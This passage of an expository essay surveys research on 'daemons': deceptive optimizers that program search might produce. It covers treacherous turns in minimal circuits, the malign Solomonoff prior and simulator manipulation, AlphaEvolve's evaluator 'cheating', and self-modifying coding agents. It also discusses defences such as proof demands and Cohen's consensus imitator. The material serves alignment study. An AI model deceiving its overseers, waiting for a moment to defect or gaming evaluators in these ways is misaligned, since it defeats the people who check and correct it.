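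Demski and Garrabrant also give a mathematical argument about the limits of testing. Suppose we need a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. We cannot understand the code, so we can only watch what it prints. For each program $p$ of length $L$, let $W_p$ be the time until it prints its first 0, with $W_p = \infty$ if it never does. The largest finite value of $W_p$ among these programs is a form of the Busy Beaver function, written $BB(L)$. To be completely sure of a program of length $L$, we would have to watch it print $BB(L)$ ones.

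$BB(L)$ grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate, and it isn't hard to see why. If we could calculate an upper limit for it, we could run any program for that long and conclude that if it hadn't printed a 0 by then, it never would. This would solve a version of the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve that in general. Averages do not rescue us either. There are only exponentially many programs of length $L$, so even if all but one of them were easy cases, the average waiting time would be

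$$\frac{BB(L)}{\exp(L)},$$

which also outgrows every computable function. Demski and Garrabrant add that it doesn't help to limit the program's computational complexity, because a program that waits before printing 0 can wait much longer with only slightly more code.

But the average is somewhat misleading, because one extreme program determines it. An AI should care more about what proportion of the programs that pass a feasible test will later fail. A program that counts to $10^{100}$ and then prints 0 needs extra code for the counter and the exception. If that code takes 50 bits, a search that weights programs by length makes the program $2^{50}$ times less likely than a plain "print 1". Preferring short programs therefore protects against accidental failures, and Demski and Garrabrant agree that short code is less likely to contain a hard-coded exception. This preference protects less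 against daemons, because a planner with a different goal needs no exception in its code. Its goal and its knowledge of its situation are enough to make it wait for the right moment.

The toy problem also assumes that nobody can read the code, and Demski and Garrabrant say the problem would be easy otherwise. A superintelligence can read code, so it doesn't have to judge programs by their output alone. It could also change what it searches for, by choosing a criterion on which daemons score badly or by accepting only programs that come with a proof.

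### Preferring the smallest or fastest program

In the worked example, ranking by length alone picked the optimizer, while counting running time favored the direct solver. Perhaps a search that minimizes only computation would never pick a daemon. Christiano raised this possibility in *Open question*, where he asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so the number of gates measures how much computation it does.

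Christiano suspected that the answer was no. A daemon that predicts the weather well only because good predictors stay in use must spend some of its computation deciding whether to predict well. A smaller circuit could leave out that decision and always try to predict well, which would save some gates and make it unable to decide otherwise. The part of the daemon that predicts the weather is already a smaller circuit of this kind.

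Christiano acknowledged in the comments that the intuition plausibly covers only downstream daemons, which perform well to serve a further goal. An upstream daemon does no scheming that a smaller circuit could leave out. Dai thought that saving computation might encourage upstream daemons. People evolved a taste for good food and a wish for friends because their ancestors could not have worked out from first principles how to have the most descendants. The smallest circuit that did as well as people in those conditions might also aim directly at such subgoals, and it would keep aiming at them after conditions changed.

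Christiano also worried about obfuscation. If cryptography has scrambled a daemon's workings so thoroughly that nobody can separate the useful parts from the rest, there is no efficient way to turn it into a smaller circuit. This rules out most of the obvious strategies for proving that a smaller one exists. A commenter replied that a proof needs only the existence of the smaller circuit, not an efficient way to find it. This is logically correct, but an AI can only use circuits it can find. It will usually have to use the smallest it has found so far, and a theorem about the smallest possible circuit would not apply to that one.

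Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a counterexample in which the smallest circuit has no bad goal but runs something that does. The circuit must handle a very large family of tasks, such as classifying new images from labeled examples. It could store the answers to every task, but this table would grow with each task added, while a learning algorithm needs about the same computation per task however many there are. With enough tasks, the smallest circuit should be one that learns, by searching for a model that fits the examples and then running it. Minimizing gates keeps the search small but does not make it look for the fastest model. If the search that needs the fewest gates is one that looks for simple models, the circuit may find a deceptive model on some tasks.

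In the formal version, Hubinger joins all the tasks into one large task. The smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the family is also the smallest for the joint task. If that circuit runs a deceptive model on any part, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively. A commenter noticed that this proof works for any property and never uses the assumption that the circuit performs a search. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the right family of tasks exists.

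Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn, since removing all unnecessary computation ought to remove the learning as well and leave only what it would have found. Hubinger replied with the task of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex, or bowl-shaped, function. With enough different functions, it seems hard to do better than gradient descent, which is a search. The commenter accepted that no table could cover infinitely many inputs but still expected good heuristics to be faster than learning. This may be true of the ideal circuit, but an AI running a search has not found the ideal heuristics, and a program that learns is often the best one available when one does not yet know how to solve a problem. Hubinger's worry therefore seems more realistic for an actual search than for the smallest possible circuit.

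Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed a different counterexample in the comments on Christiano's post. An AI plays a series of games and looks for the smallest circuit that predicts its opponent's moves. An accurate circuit has to contain something like the opponent, which is an adversary. To answer the possible objection that the AI was already searching for a model of an adversary, Kosoy adds that the opponent knows later games will be different. In the early games, the opponent simulates another agent, which chooses a strategy whose best reply is as vulnerable as possible to a counter-reply. The smallest circuit that predicts these games contains the simulated agent. The AI wins by relying on this circuit, then loses once the games change. The daemon in this counterexample is a copy of a hostile agent that was already in the AI's surroundings, so the counterexample does not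 show that a search for small circuits would produce a daemon where there was no such agent before.

Even if an AI's own search is safe, the programs it finds may run unsafe searches. Hubinger calls this general difficulty "forwarding the guarantee". A later comment on Christiano's post accepted the counterexample and suggested a repair. If a safe search method were about as effective as the alternatives, the AI could favor candidates that use the same method internally, so that the precaution passes from each level to the next. A superintelligence with sound goals would at least understand why this was worth doing. But somebody has to find a safe method first. Penalizing computation has not turned out to be one, although it probably makes elaborate scheming less likely.

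### Demanding proofs from candidates

An AI could also refuse to run any program until it has a proof that the program does what it should. Hutter's 2002 paper constructs an algorithm of this kind for any problem with a formal specification. It spends 10% of its time working through possible proofs, looking for one that shows that some program computes the specified function within a stated time limit. Another 10% goes to calculating those time limits, and the remaining 80% to running whichever proven program currently has the lowest limit. If $p$ is any provably correct program with a provable time limit $t_p(x)$, the algorithm's running time on an input $x$ is at most

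$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the limit, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on $x$.

This would be an excellent defense against daemons. The proof covers every input, so the program's answers would always be correct, whatever its goals. It could not carry out a treacherous turn through its answers, and the proven time limit would stop it from stalling. The AI would still have to isolate the program from everything except its input and output, but this is ordinary engineering.

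The main limitation is that the problem needs an exact specification. Hutter says the result is of no help for poorly specified problems, which include most of what people want done in the world. Running time is another obstacle. The constant $c_p$ contains the factor $2^{n+1}$, where $n$ is the length of the proof in bits, so for a proof of 1,000 bits this factor has more than 300 digits. But the factor is this large because the algorithm tries proofs blindly, which an AI that understands mathematics does not have to do.

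*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes three Google DeepMind systems that together produced and proved a result. AlphaEvolve, which searches over programs, found a general construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think then proved that the construction worked, and AlphaProof put the proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. The proof for the four-dimensional version was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

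In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter extends the use of proofs to programs that act in an unknown environment. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can calculate exactly what AIXI would do. Hutter therefore also designed AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per decision. At each decision $k$, a program $p$ proposes an action and claims that its policy will earn a reward of $w_k^p$. To qualify, it needs a proof that it never overrates itself:

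$$w_k^p \le V_k^p \quad \text{in every situation},$$

where $V_k^p$ is the expected future reward of following $p$'s policy.

AIXI-tl first searches every possible proof of a fixed length and keeps the programs proven to meet its conditions. For each decision, it runs all of these programs on the history so far and writes their output to a separate tape, where it has no effect on the world. It then carries out only the action of the program with the highest reward estimate. A program that runs out of time gets an estimate of zero. Hutter proves that AIXI-tl's reward estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that meets the conditions. The setup time is on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, where $l_P$ is the length of the proofs, and each decision takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps, so AIXI-tl could run only on toy problems.

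AIXI-tl prevents a candidate program from winning by overstating the reward it will earn, but it does not require the program to share the agent's goal. Suppose there is a proof that one program will earn at least 90 units of reward, and the best guarantee proved for any other program is 80. The first program wins, and it can pursue any other aim that is compatible with earning 90. This is less alarming if the reward captures everything that the AI values, because the AI still gets the highest guaranteed reward available. However, Hutter notes that some programs could produce good actions without being able to justify them within the allowed time, and AIXI-tl would pass over these in favor of a worse program with a better proof.

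Hutter mentions another limitation that is more worrying in this context. A program in control might steer the environment toward situations it is specialized for. It would then be hard for other programs to take over, much as it is hard for a chess player to continue somebody else's game, and they might be able to do so only when a new episode begins. The program could become entrenched this way without lying, so an AI that demands honest estimates would also have to check whether it could still replace the program later.

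### What program search has produced since 2025

Practical systems mostly do without proofs. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change increased its expected utility. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which uses program search to evolve optimizers that can learn, nobody had a feasible implementation until powerful language models arrived, and the systems that followed replaced the proof with tests.

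AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is the best known of the new systems. A user supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs, and a language model writes modified versions of programs in a collection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that the system compiles and scores each new version, returns only the highest-ranking correct ones to the collection, and uses techniques to preserve some variety. The language model learns nothing permanent during this process. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that discovery happens entirely while the trained model is in use, which makes this a runtime search.

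AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code using thousands of samples from a language model, whereas an older system, FunSearch, evolved 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several cases. On one of the simpler problems, it beat the published record with a cheap language model at a cost of a few dollars.

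Their usual way of running AlphaEvolve is especially relevant to daemons, because each candidate was itself a search program. The system gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and scored it by the best object it produced. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of objects. The highest-scoring programs tended to explore widely early in a run and specialize in small refinements later.

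These programs meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer, or come very close. A deployed system's search selected and ran them, so the first three links of the daemon argument already hold in practice. The toy model in the same paper suggests that a search for a single answer is unlikely to produce a searcher unless searchers are very easy to find. Here they were easy to find because the language model could write one and the researchers asked it to.

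The fourth link is missing, because the programs searched for objects that scored well on an evaluator the users had written. The programs also had little chance to gain influence, since the lasting product was usually a mathematical object that the researchers could examine without trusting the program that found it. Georgiev and colleagues did see what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited gaps between the evaluator and the real problem. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it can happen without any program having a goal of its own. A search that selects for a score will find programs that get the score in unintended ways if they are easier to reach than the real solutions.

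The candidates in the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) are more like agents. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed parameters and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to create a new agent, which the system then tests on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

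This design has unusually loose rules for keeping agents. An agent enters the archive if its code works and it can still edit code, even if it scores poorly, and every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent. Zhang and colleagues chose these rules because a mediocre agent may contain an idea that becomes useful much later. A candidate can therefore persist and influence its successors without ever having the best score, which is relevant to the daemon argument. However, the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, and the experiments ran in isolated environments under human oversight.

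The evolved agents probably count as optimizers when they plan how to complete a programming task, but their goal is the task they were given. These results show no sign that any of them, or any AlphaEvolve program, had acquired a separate goal. This is weak evidence because the researchers were looking for better performance and the candidates were far less capable than a superintelligence. A positive finding would also be hard to interpret. All of the agents ran on language models that were already trained, so if an agent had pursued a strange goal, that goal would most likely have come from the model's training.

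Many similar systems have appeared since. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) refers to ShinkaEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, which all came out within a year of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is open source and keeps several separate populations of programs, and a mixture of language models proposes changes to them. In all of these systems, a language model or coding agent does work that older methods left to random variation.

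Later designs also give the candidates more control over the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent decides how to conduct the search, and the main fixed element is a verifier that scores the results. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, let agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. An agent that can rewrite the procedure for making its successors could pass on a goal, if it ever has one, much more directly than an AlphaEvolve program, which can influence later candidates only through its score and the code they inherit.

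## Searching over hypotheses that contain agents

To predict what will happen next, an AI searches over hypotheses about what is producing its observations, and it relies most on those that have fitted the observations so far. Some of these hypotheses may contain minds with goals, because an accurate account of the world includes people and may include other AIs. It is harder for an AI to set aside a hypothesis that keeps predicting correctly than to refuse to install a scheduling program it distrusts. Its beliefs affect everything it does, so even if it has the right goals, it may still cause harm when those beliefs are false.

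### Weighting programs by length

Most discussion of this danger concerns an idealized method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method treats every program as a hypothesis. It discards the programs whose output conflicts with the data and halves the weight of the rest for each bit of length. The probability of a string of data $x$ is then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

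where $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, $U(p)$ is what it prints when it runs program $p$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. This is the Solomonoff prior. The probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, which is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next.

Suppose that only two programs match the data so far. One is 300 bits long and prints 1 next, and the other is 310 bits long and prints 0. The odds in favor of 1 are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, so the method gives 0 a probability of about 0.1%. Further data changes these odds only when the programs disagree and one of them turns out to be wrong.

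The prior doesn't depend on running time, so a program that needs longer than the age of the universe gets the same weight as an instant one of the same length. Program lengths also depend on the choice of $U$. Switching to a different computer changes them by at most a constant, but a 50-bit constant can change a program's weight by a factor of about $10^{15}$.

### Worlds inside a program

In 2016 Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its programs would try to manipulate whoever used it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives the fullest exposition, using the example of predicting what a certain person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room, another the Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. Of these three, the one that simulates the universe may well be the shortest, since the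 universe's laws and starting conditions could be simple, whereas describing the Earth at a given moment takes an enormous amount of detail. A fourth program could simulate a different universe, in which somebody is simulating ours.

Suppose an AI uses the Solomonoff prior to predict a camera's readings, and uses those predictions to decide what machine to build. The intended hypothesis simulates our universe and outputs what the camera records. A rival hypothesis simulates some other simple universe for an immensely long time. Intelligent life evolves there, spreads, and discovers that its physics is simple. The inhabitants realize that a short program could be running their world, and that anyone using the Solomonoff prior would give that program some weight.

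They can then work out which places in their world would be easiest for a program to read data from, such as a cell that was live at the beginning. They study other universes to find predictors that make important decisions, and they make these places show the same readings as our camera. When the time comes for the decision, they change the readings so that the AI builds the machine they want.

This sounds far more complicated than a camera, but most of the complication arises as the simulated world runs, so it doesn't have to be in the program. The honest hypothesis has to specify one camera out of everything in the universe that could be a source of data. The following invented figures show how the honest hypothesis could lose.

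| What the program must specify | Honest hypothesis | Manipulated hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Where to read the data | 300 bits | 50 bits |
| That the inhabitants attempt this (1 chance in 1,000) | – | 10 bits |
| That they target our camera (1 of a million targets) | – | 20 bits |
| Total | 800 bits | 580 bits |

With these figures, the manipulated hypothesis has $2^{220}$ times the weight of the honest one. The inhabitants save information by targeting only data that matters to them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favors them, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the rest, they could give the cases they care about $10^9$ to $10^{12}$ times more weight, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

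Xu compares the result to a programming language in which programmers have to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest programs in this language would put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call a command to run it. Any security features of the outer language would be useless, because nearly all the computation would happen in Python. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts well may rely on another agent's reasoning.

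### How much information a world needs

Xu also estimates the size of such a program. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, can support very complicated structures. Programmers who compete to write short code have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and Xu counts the shortest version as about 4 bytes of real information. An eight-by-eight starting pattern would add 8 bytes, and a rule for reading one cell at long intervals about 2. Xu puts the total at roughly 16 bytes and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range for a world that produces intelligent life.

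By the time of an important decision, the data the AI has seen must reveal that somebody is using the Solomonoff prior, which version they are using, and that a lot depends on the answer. Xu estimates this data at a megabyte or more and concludes that any program that fits it must be at least about a million bytes long. Specifying a world of manipulators would add only a thousand bytes.

But the manipulated hypothesis has to be shorter than the honest one, and this comparison doesn't show that it is. A very short program can produce a megabyte of observations, just as a few lines of code can print a million digits of pi. If 200 bytes are enough to specify our physics and the location of the camera, the manipulators' world and the rest of their hypothesis must fit into fewer than 200 bytes. Nobody knows either figure. A later reviewer of Xu's post made a similar complaint, that arguing in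 words makes it hard to count "pigeons versus holes". We would need to know how many programs of a given length contain worlds of manipulators, and how many users of the prior there are for them to target.

### Objections to the argument

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly a million times and then lie without containing an instruction to switch. The program's inhabitants decide to predict well at first and lie later because this serves their goals, which come from evolution in their world. This answers the most natural objection, that malice adds complexity because an instruction to switch would make the program longer than one that only predicts correctly. A treacherous planner found by program search avoids the length penalty in the same way.

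One objection is that the influences might cancel out, because there may be many such worlds with conflicting values, pushing a decision in opposite directions. If the inhabitants expect this, they may not try to influence it. Xu replies that a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest world could outweigh all the rest combined. Different civilizations would also care about different decisions. Even a hundred equally influential civilizations could share the benefits if each tried to exert influence with a probability of 1%. Cancellation would also do little to help the AI. If manipulators held nearly all the weight and pulled equally in every direction, the AI's predictions would be noise, which is hardly better for it than false ones.

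The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. The prior doesn't penalize long running times, but the inhabitants of a simulated world have limited resources and would have to use many of them to study other universes. Xu thinks they might still find this worthwhile, because they would do the work once and gain influence in many places, and some of them would live in worlds where computing power is abundant. This reply is weaker if an effective lie depends on exact details of our history, which only a very precise simulation could reproduce. Xu suggests using such a detail to choose which version of the prior we use, so that manipulators would need a lot of computation to predict it.

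The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in 2024, in one of the posts listed under LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*. The halting problem makes the Solomonoff prior uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can use it exactly or simulate someone who does. People could only use a practical approximation, which would favor programs that give answers quickly. A program that has to run an entire universe first is extremely slow, so that universe's inhabitants would have little weight in the approximations people use, even though they could influence the exact prior.

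Defenders reply that manipulators don't need to simulate the predictor. Similarly, one of ten experts advising a government can often guess what will impress it without building a copy of it. This reply is plausible, but it only explains how manipulators could know what to say. It mostly doesn't answer the objection about speed, so the argument works much better as a warning about a certain kind of reasoning than as a forecast about anything a computer will run.

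### An oracle that suspects a simulation

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without most of this machinery. In Matolcsi's story, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe after each possible decision. Aliens demand territory, and the government asks the oracle whether the president, looking back after ten years, would be more likely to approve of going to war or of giving in. The demands are unjust, and by any ordinary calculation humans would win the war.

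The oracle considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulating only the oracle and its inputs would take little compute, so some civilization might run millions of such simulations for every real decision of this importance. One reason to do so would be to influence real oracles that reason this way. The oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilizations than human values, so the simulators would probably favor the aliens. They would show a satisfied president if the oracle recommended giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war. Since the oracle believes it is probably in a simulation, it predicts that giving in will lead to approval.

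This can happen even if nobody uses the Solomonoff prior. Manipulators in Matolcsi's version gain weight by running many simulations, whereas in the original argument they gain it because a short program can specify their world and their output. The oracle also never runs the manipulators and only reasons about what they would do, so no daemon is active inside it, and isolating or deleting suspicious programs would not help.

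Matolcsi traces the failure to two mistakes. The first is that the oracle's probabilities differ from those of the people it advises. A farmer on the border has good reason to doubt that anyone would simulate a farmer's life in detail just to influence an oracle, but the oracle may conclude that the farmer does not exist. The second is to ask for probabilities when the decision depends on expected values. Suppose the oracle is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, but a correct decision matters a million times more in the real world. The real world then has a weight of $0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$ and the simulation has a weight of $0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$, so the government should decide as if the situation were real.

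An AI with sound goals is better protected than this oracle because it would weigh the stakes itself. But this protection depends on the stakes being higher in the real world, and Matolcsi acknowledges that simulators with huge resources could offer very large rewards. Matolcsi also expects the issue to have little practical importance in the intermediate term, since relying on such an oracle would be dangerous for more ordinary reasons.

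### Whether the beliefs would be wrong

If the AI has good evidence that it is in a simulation, believing so is not an error, and it seems odd to call the belief an attack. Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign-prior argument for this reason, but *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025) reports a partial change of mind after conversations with several researchers. Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Its prior treats the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as just as plausible a source of data as a camera attached to a thinking machine, so the fact that its data comes from such a camera needs explaining. A hypothesis about simulators explains this with almost no added complexity, because simulators would only be interested in decision-makers. People who know that anything that reasons about the universe must be part of it would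 not find the data surprising.

Wyeth compares this to an argument for God, which says that I was unlikely to be a conscious being instead of a rock, so perhaps a conscious being made the universe and takes a personal interest in me. A method that starts by assigning a high probability to being a rock would give this argument much more weight than it should.

Wyeth still thinks the argument assumes a lot about the manipulators' world. It must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time also takes information. The inhabitants must care strongly about other universes, have plenty of spare computing power, and perhaps coordinate with other civilizations like their own. Our universe must be computable, and preferably simple, for them to simulate it.

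The AI should also become less confident that simulators exist if it expects them to interfere after each important decision and they never do. In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Dai argued that simulators could keep ending the simulations in which they had interfered and starting new ones that match our history up to the present, so the simulations' combined weight would not fall. Wyeth thinks this would eventually fail, because only a limited number of moments can be specified with little information, but that it might take many years. Overall, Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

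In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argued that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff's method and that three ingredients are enough to cause it: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations, and enough intelligence to reason about what other universes might contain. Any powerful AI would have the first and third, so Kosoy would change the second by having the AI form hypotheses about the world as a whole, with its own camera as one object in it. A hypothesis about simulators would then gain no advantage from explaining why the AI is looking through this particular camera.

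One respondent objected that no argument about simulators could persuade a sensible person to stab a family member. Kosoy answered that people already do unpleasant things, such as surgery, when they are confident enough of the benefits, and that good evidence about simulators might make them equally confident. The respondent suggested that an AI could avoid rethinking its whole picture of reality without supervision. This seems fairly practical for a superintelligence with sound goals, at least as a temporary measure. Such an AI can recognize a conclusion that would reverse everything it was trying to do and treat it as evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.

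### Why a bound on total error leaves room for manipulation

If a computable process generates the data, the total error of Solomonoff's method is guaranteed to be finite. John Wentworth, another reviewer of Xu's post, thought this guarantee showed that something was wrong with the malign-prior argument. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the usual bound for Bayesian prediction as log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

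The reason is simple. If the honest program has $K$ bits and gives the data the probability $P(x)$, it contributes $2^{-K} P(x)$ to the total, so

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K} P(x), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad -\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 P(x) + K.$$

$-\log_2 M(x)$ measures how badly the method has predicted the data. It grows by 1 bit when the method gave a probability of one half to what happened, and by 20 bits when it gave a probability of about one in a million. The inequality means that the method can do at most $K$ bits worse than the honest program in total, however long it runs.

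Suppose $K$ is 1,000. Over a billion predictions, the average excess error is then at most a millionth of a bit. But the bound also allows fifty mistakes of 20 bits each, in which the AI is practically certain of something false. It limits the total error, not when the mistakes occur. If they occur in the fifty predictions that matter most, they could ruin the AI even if it is right about everything else, and perhaps even one of them could.

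Manipulators use up the allowance by lying. If a lie makes the AI give the truth a probability of one in a million, the honest program must hold no more than about a millionth of the total weight at that moment. When the lie fails, the programs that told it lose most of their weight, and the honest program's share rises by a factor of up to a million. After enough lies, the honest program holds most of the weight. The remaining allowance is therefore the number of bits by which the honest program still trails. Training on more data reduces this only where the manipulators' predictions differ from the honest ones, and they would keep the two identical until it was worth lying.

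Wentworth argued that in any computable world, manipulators would lose all lasting influence given enough data, and that they become dangerous only where this guarantee fails. It fails if the world contains Solomonoff's method or reacts to its predictions, because such a world is not computable. Wentworth expected that a better theory of agents that are part of their environment would remove the problem.

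However, a respondent pointed out that manipulators could lie only about important decisions on which the AI gets no feedback. Suppose they make it falsely predict that plan A will be a disaster. The AI chooses plan B, so nobody ever sees what plan A would have done. The lie changes the decision but uses up none of the allowance, because the method can never check it. In the comments on Wyeth's post, a skeptic about error bounds made the same point and offered perhaps $400 for a convincing account of how such bounds could rule out optimizers among the hypotheses.

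The respondent to Wentworth agreed that all this was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. The error bound rules out constant manipulation, and a hypothesis loses weight whenever the AI checks one of its predictions and finds it false. The bound offers much less protection against a single irreversible mistake, or against false beliefs about what would follow from actions the AI never takes.

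### What survives in a bounded system

A real AI has limited time and memory, and this removes the most extravagant part of the argument. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposed replacing Solomonoff's method with a finite version that considers only programs below some length and gives up on each after a fixed time. Much the same guarantee then holds, except that it compares the method only with predictors that fit within the limits. (Wyeth noted that this is closer to Schmidhuber's speed prior, which penalizes slow programs, than to Hutter's AIXI-tl.)

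A time limit should exclude almost any program that simulates a universe from its beginning until life evolves. If the simulation takes $10^{60}$ steps and a direct predictor takes $10^{12}$, a penalty of 1 bit for each doubling of the running time, as in Levin search, adds about 199 bits for the simulation and about 40 for the direct predictor. The manipulators' program would have to be roughly 160 bits shorter than the direct predictor to score equally well, and a strict limit of $10^{30}$ steps would exclude it altogether.

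The same limit excludes a full simulation of our own universe, which was the honest hypothesis. The remaining hypotheses are shortcuts, such as rules of thumb and approximate theories, and programs that learn. Another commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the search would probably find a more efficient method of prediction and rely on that. This would be an improvement if the new method were just a better statistical technique. But the method might have goals of its own, which would put the AI in much the same position as one that had installed a planner it did not understand. Hubinger's example of a small circuit that runs a search for a model shows that favoring fast programs doesn't reliably prevent this.

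An optimizer inside a hypothesis has to be more efficient than the system considering it, or the system would do better to make the prediction itself. In the discussion of Xu's post, one respondent concluded that an AI that runs hypotheses much smarter than itself is doing "a terrible job" of using its resources. Kosoy objected that an AI can reason about an intelligent manipulator without running one, which wastes very few resources. Each is right about a different case. An AI could reason its way into a bad decision, as Matolcsi's oracle does, with quite modest computing power. A hidden optimizer taking over a superintelligence's predictions seems much less likely, because the superintelligence would have to be predicting badly for such a program to outperform it.

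Detailed models of other minds are a more realistic concern. Suppose an AI is negotiating with a rival AI and simulates it closely to predict which offers it will accept. The simulation has the rival's goals and much of its intelligence, so the negotiating AI is running an optimizer that opposes it. If the simulated rival works out that somebody is consulting it, it may claim that it would refuse anything below 90% of the disputed resources. The real rival might accept 60%, in which case the prediction is wrong in the rival's favor.

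The agent in Taylor's 2017 example takes a similar risk when it simulates another mind to get a rocket design. In both cases the optimizer is a copy of a mind that already exists or that the AI has deliberately specified, so it doesn't have to evolve or be found by an improbable search. The first three links of the daemon argument therefore hold almost automatically. The lie is also easier to detect than a lie about other universes, because the AI can test it by offering 70%.

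An AI can usually avoid running such minds. For example, it can use statistics to predict how ten million voters will react to a tax, without simulating any voter who can plan. It can also use a model too coarse to work out that it is a model, or use it only for questions whose answers are easy to check. These precautions reduce accuracy somewhat, especially when the other mind is very capable and the AI has few past examples of its behavior. A superintelligence would probably most need to predict minds as capable as its own, though it would meet few of them.

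### Asking several hypotheses at once

When a predictor averages over hypotheses, the one with the most weight can determine the prediction. Cohen and colleagues designed a predictor that acts only when its leading hypotheses agree and asks for help when they do not. In their setting, an AI learns to imitate a "demonstrator", such as a human expert, in a world that never resets. Each hypothesis $\pi'$ models the demonstrator by assigning a probability to every possible action.

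At each step, the imitator ranks the models by their current weight. It takes a model seriously if the model's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. For each action $a$, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in this leading group $G$ gives it:

$$\pi^{i}(a) = \min_{\pi' \in G} \pi'(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \pi^{i}(a).$$

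If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. The leftover probability $\theta$ is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose a manipulative model has 90% of the weight and assigns a harmful action a probability of 0.99, while an honest model has the other 10% and assigns it 0.001. Averaging them would make the imitator take the harmful action 89% of the time. The consensus rule reduces this to 0.1% and makes the imitator ask for help about 99% of the time. As long as the true model is in the leading group, a manipulative model can block an action or cause a delay, but it cannot make the imitator choose any action more often than the true model allows. Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) therefore presented the result as a limit on what mesa-optimizers could accomplish.

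If the true model has an initial weight of $w$, the probability that it always stays in the leading group is at least $1 - \alpha/w$. Setting $\alpha$ at a hundredth of $w$ therefore gives a probability of at least 99%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests for help become rarer over time:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^{\,3}\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

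where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The imitator may go on asking forever, but the chance that it asks at any given step must shrink toward zero. They prove further that if an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. This second guarantee requires that the world respond in the same way to an action whoever chose it. It is also fairly weak, because the bound on the imitator's risk falls much more slowly than the demonstrator's own risk does.

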